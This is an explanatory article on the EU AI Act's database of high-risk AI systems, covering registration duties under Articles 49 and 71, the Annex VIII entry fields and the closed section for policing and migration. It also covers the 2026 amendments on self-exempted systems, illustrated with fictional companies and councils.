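# The EU database of high-risk AI systems: registration under Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act

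## What the 2024 Act requires: who registers and what an entry contains

The EU database of high-risk AI systems is an online register required by the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must set up and run it. Companies that develop certain AI systems must register them before putting them on the market, and public bodies must register their use of such systems before it begins. Anyone will be able to read most entries. In mid-2026 the register existed only as a test site.

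Recital 131, one of the numbered statements of reasons that come before the Act's articles, gives two aims for the database: to ease the work of the Commission and the Member States, and to "increase the transparency towards the public" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 131 Registration obligations for providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems*). The same entry has to serve both aims, and it serves the first one better. An inspector who finds a questionable system in the register can demand the technical file from the company behind it. Members of the public can't, so the entry is almost all the information they have about the system.

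### Which systems count, and who answers for them

"High-risk" is a legal category. The Act bans a few uses of AI outright, and it allows high-risk systems on condition that they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system can fall into the category through EU product-safety law, which Annex I of the Act lists: AI that works as a safety component in a lift or a medical device, for example, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or it can fall into the category through Annex III, a list of eight areas of use:

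1. biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
2. critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
3. education and vocational training
4. employment, including recruitment, promotion and dismissal
5. essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance and emergency calls
6. law enforcement
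7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the courts and democratic processes

The database covers only AI systems in the areas listed in Annex III. AI inside a medical scanner may be high-risk and still not appear there, because recital 131 leaves out systems related to products under EU product law. Annex III systems for critical infrastructure are entered in national registers instead. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though it falls in a listed area, files a shorter entry.

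The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 131* defines both. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software house that sells an exam-marking tool is a provider, and the university that marks with it is a deployer. A provider based outside the EU needs an authorised representative inside it, who can handle the registration. National market surveillance authorities check whether providers, deployers and their AI systems comply with the Act, and can order corrections.

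### How public bodies came under the duty

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required providers to register high-risk AI systems, but placed no such duty on the bodies that use them. According to a summary by the European Parliament, registration in a public, EU-wide database would let authorities, users and other interested people verify whether a high-risk system complied with the law. A reader could have learned from the database that a tool for assessing benefit claims was on sale in a country, but not which agency used it.

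The national governments closed part of that gap in their common position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It required public authorities, agencies and bodies to register themselves and "select the system that they envisage to use", but exempted police, border, immigration and asylum bodies. It was the first of the three institutions' formal positions to include a duty for deployers.

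Parliament went further in the text it adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Members wanted registration to be mandatory for public bodies and for "gatekeepers", the very large platform companies that the EU regulates under its Digital Markets Act, and optional for any other deployer. They also wanted a new entry immediately after each substantial modification of a system, and entries for foundation models, the large general models on which other products build, with details of training resources and benchmark results. EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of legal texts, shows Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's wording.

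Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The final text kept the duty on public bodies but dropped the gatekeeper duty and the foundation-model entries. Voluntary registration and the registration of substantial modifications remain only in recital 131, which helps courts interpret the Act but is not binding by itself. Article 71 provides for deployer entries only from the public sector, so it is unclear on what legal basis a private company could register voluntarily as a deployer.

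### Who must register, and when

The European Commission's *Article 49* page gives the article's current wording, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, the provider of a high-risk system in Annex III must register itself and the system before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. Placing on the market means making the system available in the EU for the first time, so the duty applies before the first sale and not again for each new customer. Putting into service means supplying the system directly to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself, so the duty also applies to organisations that build a system and never sell it.

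Paragraph 2 requires registration by the same deadline for self-exempted systems, those that a provider has judged not to be high-risk despite their area of use. Under paragraph 3, public authorities, EU institutions and agencies, and persons acting on their behalf must register themselves, select the system and register its use before they put it into service or use it. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

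Private deployers have no duty to register, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirm. A bank that scores loan applicants, a supermarket chain that filters job applications and a private school that grades with AI can all stay out of the register, however many people they assess. The register can therefore give a view of the systems on offer and of the public sector's use of them, but not the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" that the Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes.

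### What the provider enters

Annex VIII lists the information each entry must contain, which registrants must keep up to date. Section A, for providers of high-risk systems, has thirteen points, and Section C, for public-sector deployers, has five. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows no change to either section from the July 2026 amendments.

Points 1 to 3 of Section A cover the names, addresses and contact details of the provider, anyone filing on its behalf, and any authorised representative. An outsider can use these details to find out whom to write to and whom to hold responsible. Point 4 covers the trade name and any further reference that makes the system identifiable and traceable. These identifiers matter because vendors rename products, and a journalist or trade union will often start with a name from a contract or invoice.

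Points 5 and 6 of Annex VIII require the most substantive information. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose and the components and functions that the AI supports, and give a "basic and concise description" of the data and inputs the system uses and of its operating logic. The Commission's 2021 text required only the intended purpose here, and the additions closely follow Parliament's 2023 amendments. A careful provider could tell an outsider a good deal in these two fields, but Annex VIII sets no minimum that would clearly rule out an entry saying only that the system analyses candidate data using machine learning.

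Point 7 gives the system's status, which can be on the market or in service, no longer on the market or in service, or recalled. There is no field for why a system was recalled. Point 10 lists the Member States where the system has been available but doesn't name customers.

An outsider can easily read too much into the three points that concern proof of compliance, because in most providers' public entries for high-risk systems the evidence comes from the company selling the system. Points 8 and 9 are the details and a scanned copy of a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has designated to assess systems. According to the Commission's Frequently Asked Questions, a registrant needs that certificate only for biometric systems under point 1 of Annex III. In the other areas providers assess their own systems, so the two fields will normally be empty.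 A provider's public entry for a high-risk system does include point 11, a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, which is the provider's own signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Point 12 is the electronic instructions for use, which providers of policing and migration systems leave out. Parliament had voted to delete this field, but it may be the most informative one, because Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions the level of accuracy against which they tested the system and any known circumstances that could affect it. Point 13 is an optional link to further information.

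The database has no separate field for accuracy, error rates or test results. Any such figures will appear only in uploaded manuals, in whatever form each provider chose, so nobody will be able to sort or compare systems by them. The database also has no field specifically for training data, and none for differences in performance between groups of people, serious incidents, complaints, the number of customers or the number of people the system has assessed.

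### What a public body enters

Section C requires much less information. The deployer gives its own name and contact details (point 1), those of the person filing on its behalf (point 2), and a link to the provider's entry (point 3). It also provides a summary of the findings of its fundamental rights impact assessment (point 4), which Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to carry out before they first use a high-risk system. Where data-protection law also required an impact assessment, the deployer provides a summary of that too (point 5).

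The link in point 3 ties a named authority to a named product, and it should let a reader find every public body that has registered the same tool. Section C has no field for what the authority does with the tool, so that is harder to find out. The comparison on EUR-Lex shows that Parliament's 2023 version would have required deployers to describe the intended use, the outcomes they sought, and where and when they would use the system. Members also wanted the categories of data, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, the people or bodies responsible for the resulting decisions. The final Act dropped all of these fields.

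Some of that information can still appear under point 4. Under Article 27 as adopted in 2024, the full assessment has to cover the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, the categories of people it is likely to affect, the risks to them, and human oversight. But the database receives only a summary of the findings, and Annex VIII does not specify the summary's length or contents, so one council could publish a page and another a sentence about the same tool. Even the full assessment need not include the number of people likely to be affected.

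### Who runs the database and who can read it

Providers and public-sector deployers enter their own data under Article 71 (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 71*). The Commission sets up and maintains the database with the Member States, and offers registrants technical and administrative support. The article does not require the Commission to check an entry before the public sees it.

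The information registered under Article 49, apart from the closed section, "shall" be publicly available in a user-friendly manner. It "should" also be easily navigable and machine-readable, though "should" is weaker than "shall" in EU drafting. Recital 131 provides for free access, keyword search and search by Annex III use case. Parliament had asked for structured data on a standardised protocol, which would have made it easier for researchers to download and analyse the register. The final text leaves the format to the Commission, which must consult experts when it sets the functional specifications.

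The database may contain personal data only as far as the Act's purposes require. In practice, this means the names and contact details of the people who are responsible for registering a system and have legal authority to represent the provider or deployer. The Commission is the controller of this data, meaning that it decides why and how to process the data, and is responsible for it under the privacy rules for EU institutions. Entries have no field for information about individuals whom the AI systems assess.

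### An example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose Tarnik Software, an invented company in Brno, has built ShortRank, a program that ranks job applications. Software that screens CVs falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment, according to AI Act Register Pilot, a compliance product. Tarnik first registers as a provider and proves its identity with documents that vary by Member State. Then, before the first sale, it fills in a form for ShortRank.

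| Section A of Annex VIII | Tarnik's entry for ShortRank |
|---|---|
| 1. Provider | Tarnik Software, Brno, with address, e-mail and telephone |
| 2. Person filing for the provider | None |
| 3. Authorised representative | None, as the company is in the EU |
| 4. Trade name and reference | ShortRank 3, product code TS-310 |
| 5. Purpose, components and functions | Ranks applications against a job description for a recruiter, who chooses whom to interview; the AI produces the score |
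| 6. Data and operating logic | CVs, application forms and the job description; a language model extracts skills and experience and scores the match |
| 7. Status | On the market |
| 8 and 9. Notified-body certificate | Not applicable |
| 10. Member States | Czechia, Germany, the Netherlands |
| 11. Declaration of conformity | Signed copy |
| 12. Instructions for use | Manual, 40 pages |
| 13. Further information | Link to the product page |

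The city council of Veldermond, also fictional, buys ShortRank for its clerical vacancies. It finds the product's entry in the database and files its own entry before any recruiter uses the tool.

| Section C of Annex VIII | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Deployer | City Council of Veldermond, personnel department, with contact details |
| 2. Person filing for the deployer | Head of recruitment, with contact details |
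| 3. Provider's entry | Link to ShortRank 3 |
| 4. Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | The tool may score applicants with career breaks too low; a recruiter reads every application in the bottom half of the ranking |
| 5. Summary of the data protection impact assessment | The council deletes scores after six months and does not use them for other vacancies |

An applicant whom Veldermond has turned down can now find out which product ranked the application, who made it, roughly how it works and what risk the council saw in it. The manual may also include an accuracy figure, if Tarnik wrote it properly. The applicant will not learn how many people the council has ranked, or how often its recruiters overrule the ranking, unless the council chooses to disclose this.

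A department store that buys the same program does not have to register its use. Its job applicants are instead covered by Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Only the applicants receive this notice, so a researcher or a union cannot use it to see how widely employers use ShortRank.

AI Act Register Pilot points out that a user who connects a general-purpose chatbot to a recruitment process becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the council had done this instead of buying ShortRank, it would have had to submit a Section A entry as well as its entry as a user.

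### What follows from not registering

Under Article 26(8), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces, a public authority or EU institution that finds no database entry for a system it plans to use must not use it and must inform the provider or the distributor. The rule applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. It gives providers that want public customers a commercial reason to register, but it does not cover sales to private firms. Article 26(8) also does not mention contractors acting for a public body, although Article 49(3) obliges them to register.

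Article 83 applies to every provider of a high-risk system. A market surveillance authority that finds a missing registration must order the provider to correct it. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales of the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Article 99, the Act's main provision on penalties, does not list Article 49 among the duties it covers, so fines for failing to register depend on other articles. Under Article 99(4), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a provider that breaches its obligations under Article 16 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists compliance with Article 49(1) among those obligations, so a provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to that maximum. For small and medium-sized companies,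 the ceiling is the lower of the two values, as DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, notes. Article 16 does not refer to Article 49(2), so a provider that fails to register a self-exempted system cannot be fined by this route.

Article 26, which covers deployers, is also on the list in paragraph 4. Article 26(8) requires public authorities to comply with Article 49 and to avoid unregistered systems, so a breach of either duty carries, in principle, the same €15 million ceiling. A city council might never pay a fine, however, because Article 99(8) lets each Member State decide how far its public authorities can be fined. Some councils may risk only a warning or an order. EU institutions come under Article 100, which caps fines for breaches of this kind at €750,000, according to the law firm CMS.

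It is less certain that a provider can be fined for a false entry than for a missing one. The Act has a lower tier of fines, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. As the compliance firm Sorena explains, this tier concerns information supplied to notified bodies or national authorities, but the EU database belongs to the Commission. To punish a misleading description of ShortRank, an authority would probably have to argue that Tarnik had never properly complied with Article 49(1).

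## Entries the public cannot see: policing, migration, borders and critical infrastructure

The section for policing, migration and border control is not public. Entries for critical infrastructure, which are held in national registers, and entries for trials of AI systems on real people may also be closed to the public.

### Which systems go into the non-public section

Article 49(4) applies only to systems that fall under points 1 (biometrics), 6 (law enforcement) or 7 (migration, asylum and border control management) of Annex III and are also "in the areas of law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control management". The second condition matters mainly for biometrics, which many organisations other than the police use.

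The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples of high-risk systems with no link to policing, including software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive, software that detects anger in the voices of call-centre customers, and a smart watch that monitors its wearer's moods. Providers must register these systems in the public part of the database. Two other examples, police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" and a system that identifies a burglary suspect from CCTV footage, would normally be registered in the non-public part.

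Stadium camera systems that identify offenders after an incident could belong in either the public or the non-public part of the database. The Act defines law enforcement as activities carried out by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, so a system that a football club runs for its own purposes probably belongs in the public part. Article 49(4) has no rule for a product sold to both clubs and police forces.

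Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, interprets the exemption more broadly, treating biometric systems in general as exempt from publication. Under that interpretation, the second condition would have no effect for point 1. The exemption also depends on how the system is used rather than which organisation uses it. If a police force screens job applicants with AI, the system comes under point 4 of Annex III, so its entry is public. Entries for AI that assists judges, which comes under point 8, are also public.

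Some security uses may have no entry even in the non-public section. The Act does not apply to national security, whichever agency uses the system. In urgent cases, as Statewatch notes, police may also start using live facial recognition in public places before they register it, provided they register it without delay.

### What a closed entry contains

Article 49(4) also shortens the entries. The table combines the list in Article 49(4) with the European Commission's current text of Annex VIII and with Annex IX, the list for real-world tests. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces Annex IX.

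| Type of entry | Registered in the non-public section | Left out altogether |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, by its provider | Names and contact details; trade name; intended purpose, components and functions; status; Member States | Data used and operating logic; notified-body certificate; declaration of conformity; instructions for use; optional link |
| Self-exempted system, by its provider | Names and contact details; trade name; intended purpose; status | The condition on which the provider relies for the exemption |
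| Use by a public body | Names and contact details; link to the provider's entry | Summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments |
| Real-world test | Identification number; names and contact details; brief description and purpose; any suspension or termination | Summary of the test plan |

Suppose the police in Veldermond, the fictional city that bought ShortRank, also buy FaceTrace, a program, also fictional, that compares faces in CCTV footage with a database of suspects. In the non-public section, an inspector could see who makes FaceTrace, what it is for, where it is on sale and that Veldermond's police use it. The entry would omit how the program works, how accurate it is, what risks the police saw in it and the notified-body certificate that some biometric systems need.

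Entries for self-exempted police systems are shorter still, partly because of an outdated cross-reference. Article 49(4)(b) requires the information in points 1 to 5, 8 and 9 of Section B of Annex VIII. Point 9 required a list of the Member States where the system had been available, but the Digital Omnibus on AI deleted it in July 2026 without correcting Article 49(4)(b), so the reference to it now has no effect. A national inspector can't tell from such an entry whether anyone uses the system in the inspector's own country, or why the provider considers it exempt. The inspector has to request the provider's written assessment, which the provider must then hand over.

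A second difficulty is whether Article 49(4) keeps entries for self-exempted systems out of the public part of the database. The paragraph expressly covers registration under Article 49(2) and lists the fields for it, which would make no sense if it excluded these systems. Someone could still argue that the entries belong in the public part, because the paragraph's opening words mention only "high-risk AI systems" and the providers consider these systems not high-risk.

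A police tool that profiles people is always high-risk, so its provider cannot exempt it. The European Commission gives the example of tools that use police, court and social services records to estimate the danger to a possible victim of domestic violence.

### Who may look

Only the Commission and the national authorities in Article 74(8) can access the database's non-public section. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, each Member State must choose a market surveillance authority for AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. This must be either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions EU law sets for data protection supervisors in policing.

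Under Article 74(9), the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. But the only supervisory authorities to which Article 49(4) gives access are those in Article 74(8). Read literally, Article 49(4) denies the Supervisor access to the entries of the agencies it oversees. Statewatch counts the Supervisor among those with access, which is probably what the legislators intended.

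These authorities can use a closed entry mainly to identify a system they may want to ask about. They can demand the provider's full documentation and training data, and the source code if other checks prove insufficient. They should also receive the fundamental rights impact assessment directly from the deployer, so the lack of a summary in the entry matters less. Statewatch doubts that they can make much use of these powers, because data protection authorities are short of money and staff and the Act gives police and migration bodies some control over access to their technical documentation.

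Article 49(4) gives no access to journalists, courts, members of parliament or the people whom the systems assess. A journalist could request the entries under Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents that the Commission holds, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It could also argue that Article 49(4) rules out disclosure by saying that "only" certain authorities have access. In mid-2026 the database held only trial entries, so nobody could yet test how the two laws interact.

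A request to the police force may be more likely to succeed. Article 49(4) restricts access to the database section, not to the force's own contracts and assessments, though national information laws usually have exceptions for policing. A request to the supervising authority looks less promising because Article 74(14) binds it to confidentiality.

Courts would have to use their ordinary powers to order disclosure, and a defence lawyer would first need some reason to suspect that the police had used AI. In a judgment on travel surveillance that Statewatch cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to challenge them.

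The Act gives affected people two rights, both weaker against the police. Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system helps to assess them, but police can delay, restrict or omit this notice, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision, unless EU or national law restricts that right. The Act does not protect people outside the EU, so a visa applicant abroad would have to rely on data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

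### Critical infrastructure and real-world tests

Article 49(5) provides only that high-risk systems in critical infrastructure "shall be registered at national level". It does not specify who must register, what the entry must contain or who may read it. The field lists in Annex VIII apply to registrations under Article 49(1) to (3), and paragraphs 1 and 3 exclude critical infrastructure systems. In the European Commission text of Article 71(4), the duty to publish covers only information in the EU database. Neither article therefore requires national registers to be public, so one country could publish its register while another does not.

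The wording also produces an odd result for systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk. Article 49(2), which covers these systems, has no exception for critical infrastructure, unlike paragraphs 1 and 3. A provider that considers its water-network software high-risk registers it nationally, where the entry may not be public, but if it concludes that the same software is not high-risk, it must register it in the public part of the EU database.

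Entries for real-world tests are the other category closed to the public. Article 60 lets providers test Annex III systems on people before putting them on the market, for up to six months, extendable once by another six. The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.

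The provider must also register the test, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out where:

- Most tests go into the EU database with all the information in Annex IX. Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can read the entry, unless the provider consents to publication.
- Police, migration and border tests go into the non-public section, without the summary of the test plan.
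- Critical infrastructure tests go into the national registers.

Providers have little reason to consent to publication, since it would show competitors what they are developing. Participants in most tests at least know about them, because they must give informed consent. Police tests can go ahead without that consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test does not harm the people involved and the provider deletes their data afterwards. Those people may never learn of the test, and the public will not learn of it either.

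Statewatch argues that leaving out the summary of the testing plan also makes supervision harder. This applies more to authorities in other countries, because the authority in the country where the test takes place already has the plan.

### How the non-public section entered the law

The Commission's 2021 draft made no exception for providers that supply the police. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for exemptions from the Act for police forces. By 19 October 2022 a compromise text in the Council exempted policing, migration, asylum and border control from the transparency rules, according to *EU* (2022), an article by the Berlin-based advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The article reports that Germany had asked for looser rules in these areas, and that sources in the German government and parliament said the demand came from the interior ministry.

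Police officers claimed some of the credit. Statewatch obtained a document that says lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, "triggered important changes in the Council position". The document says these changes included an exception from the mandatory publishing of AI systems that police use or develop. Lobbyists have an incentive to overstate their influence, but this account is compatible with AlgorithmWatch's, since interior ministries and police forces often want the same things.

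The Council's position of December 2022 kept police and border systems out of the database entirely. In October 2023 Spain, which then held the Council presidency, looked for a compromise with Parliament. In a note to the other governments, it set out two options: police and border bodies could register limited information in the public database, or register in a part closed to the public.

On 24 November the presidency combined the two restrictions, proposing in a further Council of the European Union note registration "in a secure non-public database with limited amount of information". It presented this as a safeguard against misuse of AI. The proposal was a safeguard compared with the Council's earlier position, because supervisors would at least know which systems existed, but it closed to the public a whole class of entries that the Commission's 2021 draft would have left open. The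 final Act follows the November proposal.

### Operational secrecy and public scrutiny

The governments' argument starts with the needs of police work. The presidency wrote in November 2023 that law enforcement authorities must be able to keep using AI "in their vital work". The European Commission's *Council of EU* page, which summarises the governments' 2022 position, attributes the changes for police to the need to protect "the confidentiality of sensitive operational data". A related concern is that suspects who know what tools the police have can try to avoid them.

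A bare entry for FaceTrace would reveal little sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as data on police activities whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The entry would not mention any case, suspect or camera location, and most criminals already assume that police can match faces. Disclosure is a more serious concern for rare tools, such as software that recognises an anonymous caller's voice, because the first public entry could alert a target. A complete public register would also show which forces lacked a tool, and a gang could move its business to their areas.

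The instructions for use are more sensitive. If FaceTrace's manual states that accuracy drops in poor light or with partly covered faces, a burglar could use it to avoid being recognised. That is a good reason to keep the manual from the public, but not from inspectors, who are bound to confidentiality and can demand it anyway. The better argument for short entries is that hackers would want to break into a single database containing the inner workings of Europe's police AI.

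The risk of evasion is a weaker argument for hiding entries on migration systems, because many of the people concerned are applicants, not suspects. Applicants might tailor their answers if they knew how a system scored them, but an entry limited to basic details does not include the system's operating logic. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page describes these people as often particularly vulnerable and calls the transparency of the systems "particularly important".

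Statewatch accepts that police may need to keep the details of particular investigations secret, but argues that the means and methods of policing should be open to democratic debate. It calls the Act's exemptions a "silicon curtain" and points to the United States, where police have concealed their use of facial recognition and so prevented defendants from challenging the evidence. AlgorithmWatch adds that standards should be especially high in policing and migration because the people affected have fewer means to defend themselves.

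A public entry for FaceTrace would meet part of this criticism. Veldermond's councillors could ask why the police had bought the program, and a defence lawyer would know to ask whether they had used it in a client's case. The entry would not show whether they had, or whether the program makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. The summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment would probably help public debate more than the rest of the entry, and it need not reveal anything about individual cases. Judging by what the fields contain, there is a strong case for keeping manuals and operating logic secret, but a weak one for hiding the names and purposes of widely used tools.

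Member States could publish some of this information themselves. Article 49(4) governs access to the EU database and does not forbid a police force to publish a list of its own AI systems. *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), a guest article published by the European digital rights network EDRi, presents recommendations by the group Danes je nov dan for stricter safeguards and more transparent oversight in Slovenia.

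## The attempt to end registration of self-exempted systems, November 2025 to July 2026

A provider that exempts its own system under Article 6(3) of the Act avoids almost all the duties that apply to high-risk systems, but must still register it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish that registration duty. The law that came out of the negotiations in July 2026 kept the duty and removed two fields from the registration form.

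### The four conditions

The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions, which recital 53 illustrates:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates among applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making the language of a draft more professional.
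- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is a program that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the documents in a file.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, finances or reliability. ShortRank, the fictional program from Brno that scores job applicants, does this, so its maker, Tarnik, could not exempt it by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice.

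Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, but nobody has to approve the assessment first. The provider must give the document to a national authority on request.

When a provider exempts its system, a public body that buys it does not have to register its use or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and Article 26(11) does not require any deployer to tell people that the system was used in making a decision about them. The provider's database entry may be the only official public record of the system.

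### Why the exemption came with registration

The Commission's 2021 draft had no such exemption and classed every system in an Annex III area as high-risk. The Council's position of December 2022 excluded from that class systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's text of June 2023 treated a system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, but a provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to notify the national authority, which then had three months to object.

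The final negotiations in late 2023 produced the four conditions and dropped the notification. Providers would assess their own systems, keep the assessment on file and register. The purpose, according to Recital 53, is traceability and transparency. Registration was therefore what remained of a stricter check once providers were allowed to judge their own systems.

### The Commission's case for deletion

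The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal of 19 November to simplify the Act, would have deleted Article 49(2) and all of Section B of Annex VIII, which lists the information required to register self-exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request.

The proposal's recital 9 argues that exempted systems pose no significant risk, so requiring registration would be a "disproportionate compliance burden". This fits the logic of the Act, which ties duties to risk. There is little reason to list a program that removes duplicate applications in a database of high-risk systems, where readers might take the listing as a warning. An authority with doubts about the program could still get the full assessment, which would contain far more information than a database entry.

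Registration also depends on providers admitting that their systems fall in an Annex III area. A provider that claims its product is outside Annex III altogether has nothing to register and no assessment to document, so the most evasive providers might never have appeared in the database anyway.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that some governments agreed with the Commission. Sweden wanted to go further and also abolish the duty to document the assessment, calling the duty disproportionate to the risk. France asked for a return to the Commission's text, arguing that documentation burdened small companies and start-ups, although that text had kept the documentation duty.

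Demand for this particular change is hard to gauge. The European Commission reports broad support for lower compliance costs in its consultations, but does not say in the proposal how many respondents had complained about registering exempted systems.

### Where the €100 comes from

The Commission estimated that its AI proposal as a whole could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Campaigners instead cited the saving from not having to register, about €100 per company.

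A footnote in the joint opinion of the EU's data protection bodies, discussed below, traces that number to page 78 of the Commission's staff working document accompanying the proposal. According to the footnote, the change would benefit at most 1,485 companies and save each €100, or up to €148,500 a year in total. Assuming both figures are annual, that is about 0.05% of the estimated savings from the whole proposal, even using the lower estimate.

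The estimate is per company, not per system, so a firm with a dozen exempted products might save more. It could also be too low if a company pays lawyers to check what it publishes. But the actual cost would have to be many times higher than the estimate for registration to be a serious expense, and the estimate came from the institution that wanted to abolish the duty.

### The case against deletion

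The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected to the change in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026. They supported the general aim of easing administrative burdens but wanted to keep the duty to register self-exempted systems.

Their main argument is that without registration, a provider could claim the exemption and expect nobody outside the company to notice, which would encourage providers to use it "without critical analysis". A public entry ties the provider's reputation to the claim. It also lets customers read the grounds for an exemption before they decide to use the system.

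The EDPB and EDPS also argued that registration lets authorities know about a system before it reaches the market, so they can request the assessment and intervene early. The right to request the assessment is of limited use to an authority that does not know the system exists. They added, citing a 2025 report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, that the relevant provisions are already open to differing interpretations, so even a careful provider may misjudge whether its system is exempt.

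This is a good reply to the Commission's recital 9, which says that exempted systems pose no significant risk. At the time of registration, all anyone knows is that the provider thinks so, and the register is meant to help check that judgment.

Sixty civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals made a similar case in a joint letter to members of Parliament, national governments and two commissioners. EDRi, a signatory, presents the letter in *AI Omnibus* (2026). It appeared on 11 February, two days before Parliament's deadline for amendments. EDRi warned that deleting the requirement risked turning the Act into "a form of self-regulation" and said saving €100 would not make companies meaningfully more competitive.

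Authorities would have kept the power to demand companies' assessments and overrule them, so calling the proposal "self-regulation" slightly overstates it. But the public would have had no way of knowing which companies had exempted their systems.

### From deletion to a shorter form

The Council turned against deletion early. The first compromise draft from Cyprus, which then held the presidency, is dated 22 January on the Austrian parliament's website (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text*, 2026). A Council presidency note that appears to belong to that draft proposed reinstating registration but deleting two points of Section B: the short summary of the grounds for the exemption (point 7) and the list of Member States where the system was available (point 9).

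Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* counted 226 pages of national comments and amendments on the entire first draft. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, kept the presidency's solution and rewrote recital 9 to call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Commission had called it disproportionate.

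The governments' comments on this second draft, which the Council of the EU compiled on 5 March, show how they divided:

| Government | Position on exempted systems |
|---|---|
| Germany | Keep registration, which takes little effort compared with the assessment; without it, authorities have no clear picture of potentially high-risk systems in use |
| Italy | Keep registration and point 7; point 9 also matters, but could go for exempted systems |
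| Ireland | Accept a shorter form, but show whether a system is in use in a given Member State |
| Estonia | Removal acceptable in principle, but only with light safeguards against strategic use of the exemption, such as a simplified entry |
| France | Return to the Commission's proposal |
| Sweden | Drop the duty to document the assessment as well |

Italy made the most practical objection. It argued that point 6, in which the provider names the condition it relies on, did not give an authority enough information to judge the reasoning behind an exemption or decide which cases to take up first. Ireland wanted to keep the geographical information, which Italy was prepared to give up, but both that field and the one Italy wanted to keep were removed.

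Parliament also restored the registration duty in its negotiating position, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman on the start of the trilogues. In these closed talks, Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law. Since Parliament and the Council had both rejected deleting the duty, the remaining issue was what information the form should require.

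Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) dates the negotiations to 6 May and reports that the Member States' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May.

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) and entered into force three days later.

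### What the final text changed

The change to registration is one line: "in Annex VIII, section B, points 7 and 9 are deleted". The European Parliament and Council of the EU left Articles 6(3), 6(4) and 49(2) unchanged, so the four conditions, the written assessment and the duty to register before the system goes on the market remain.

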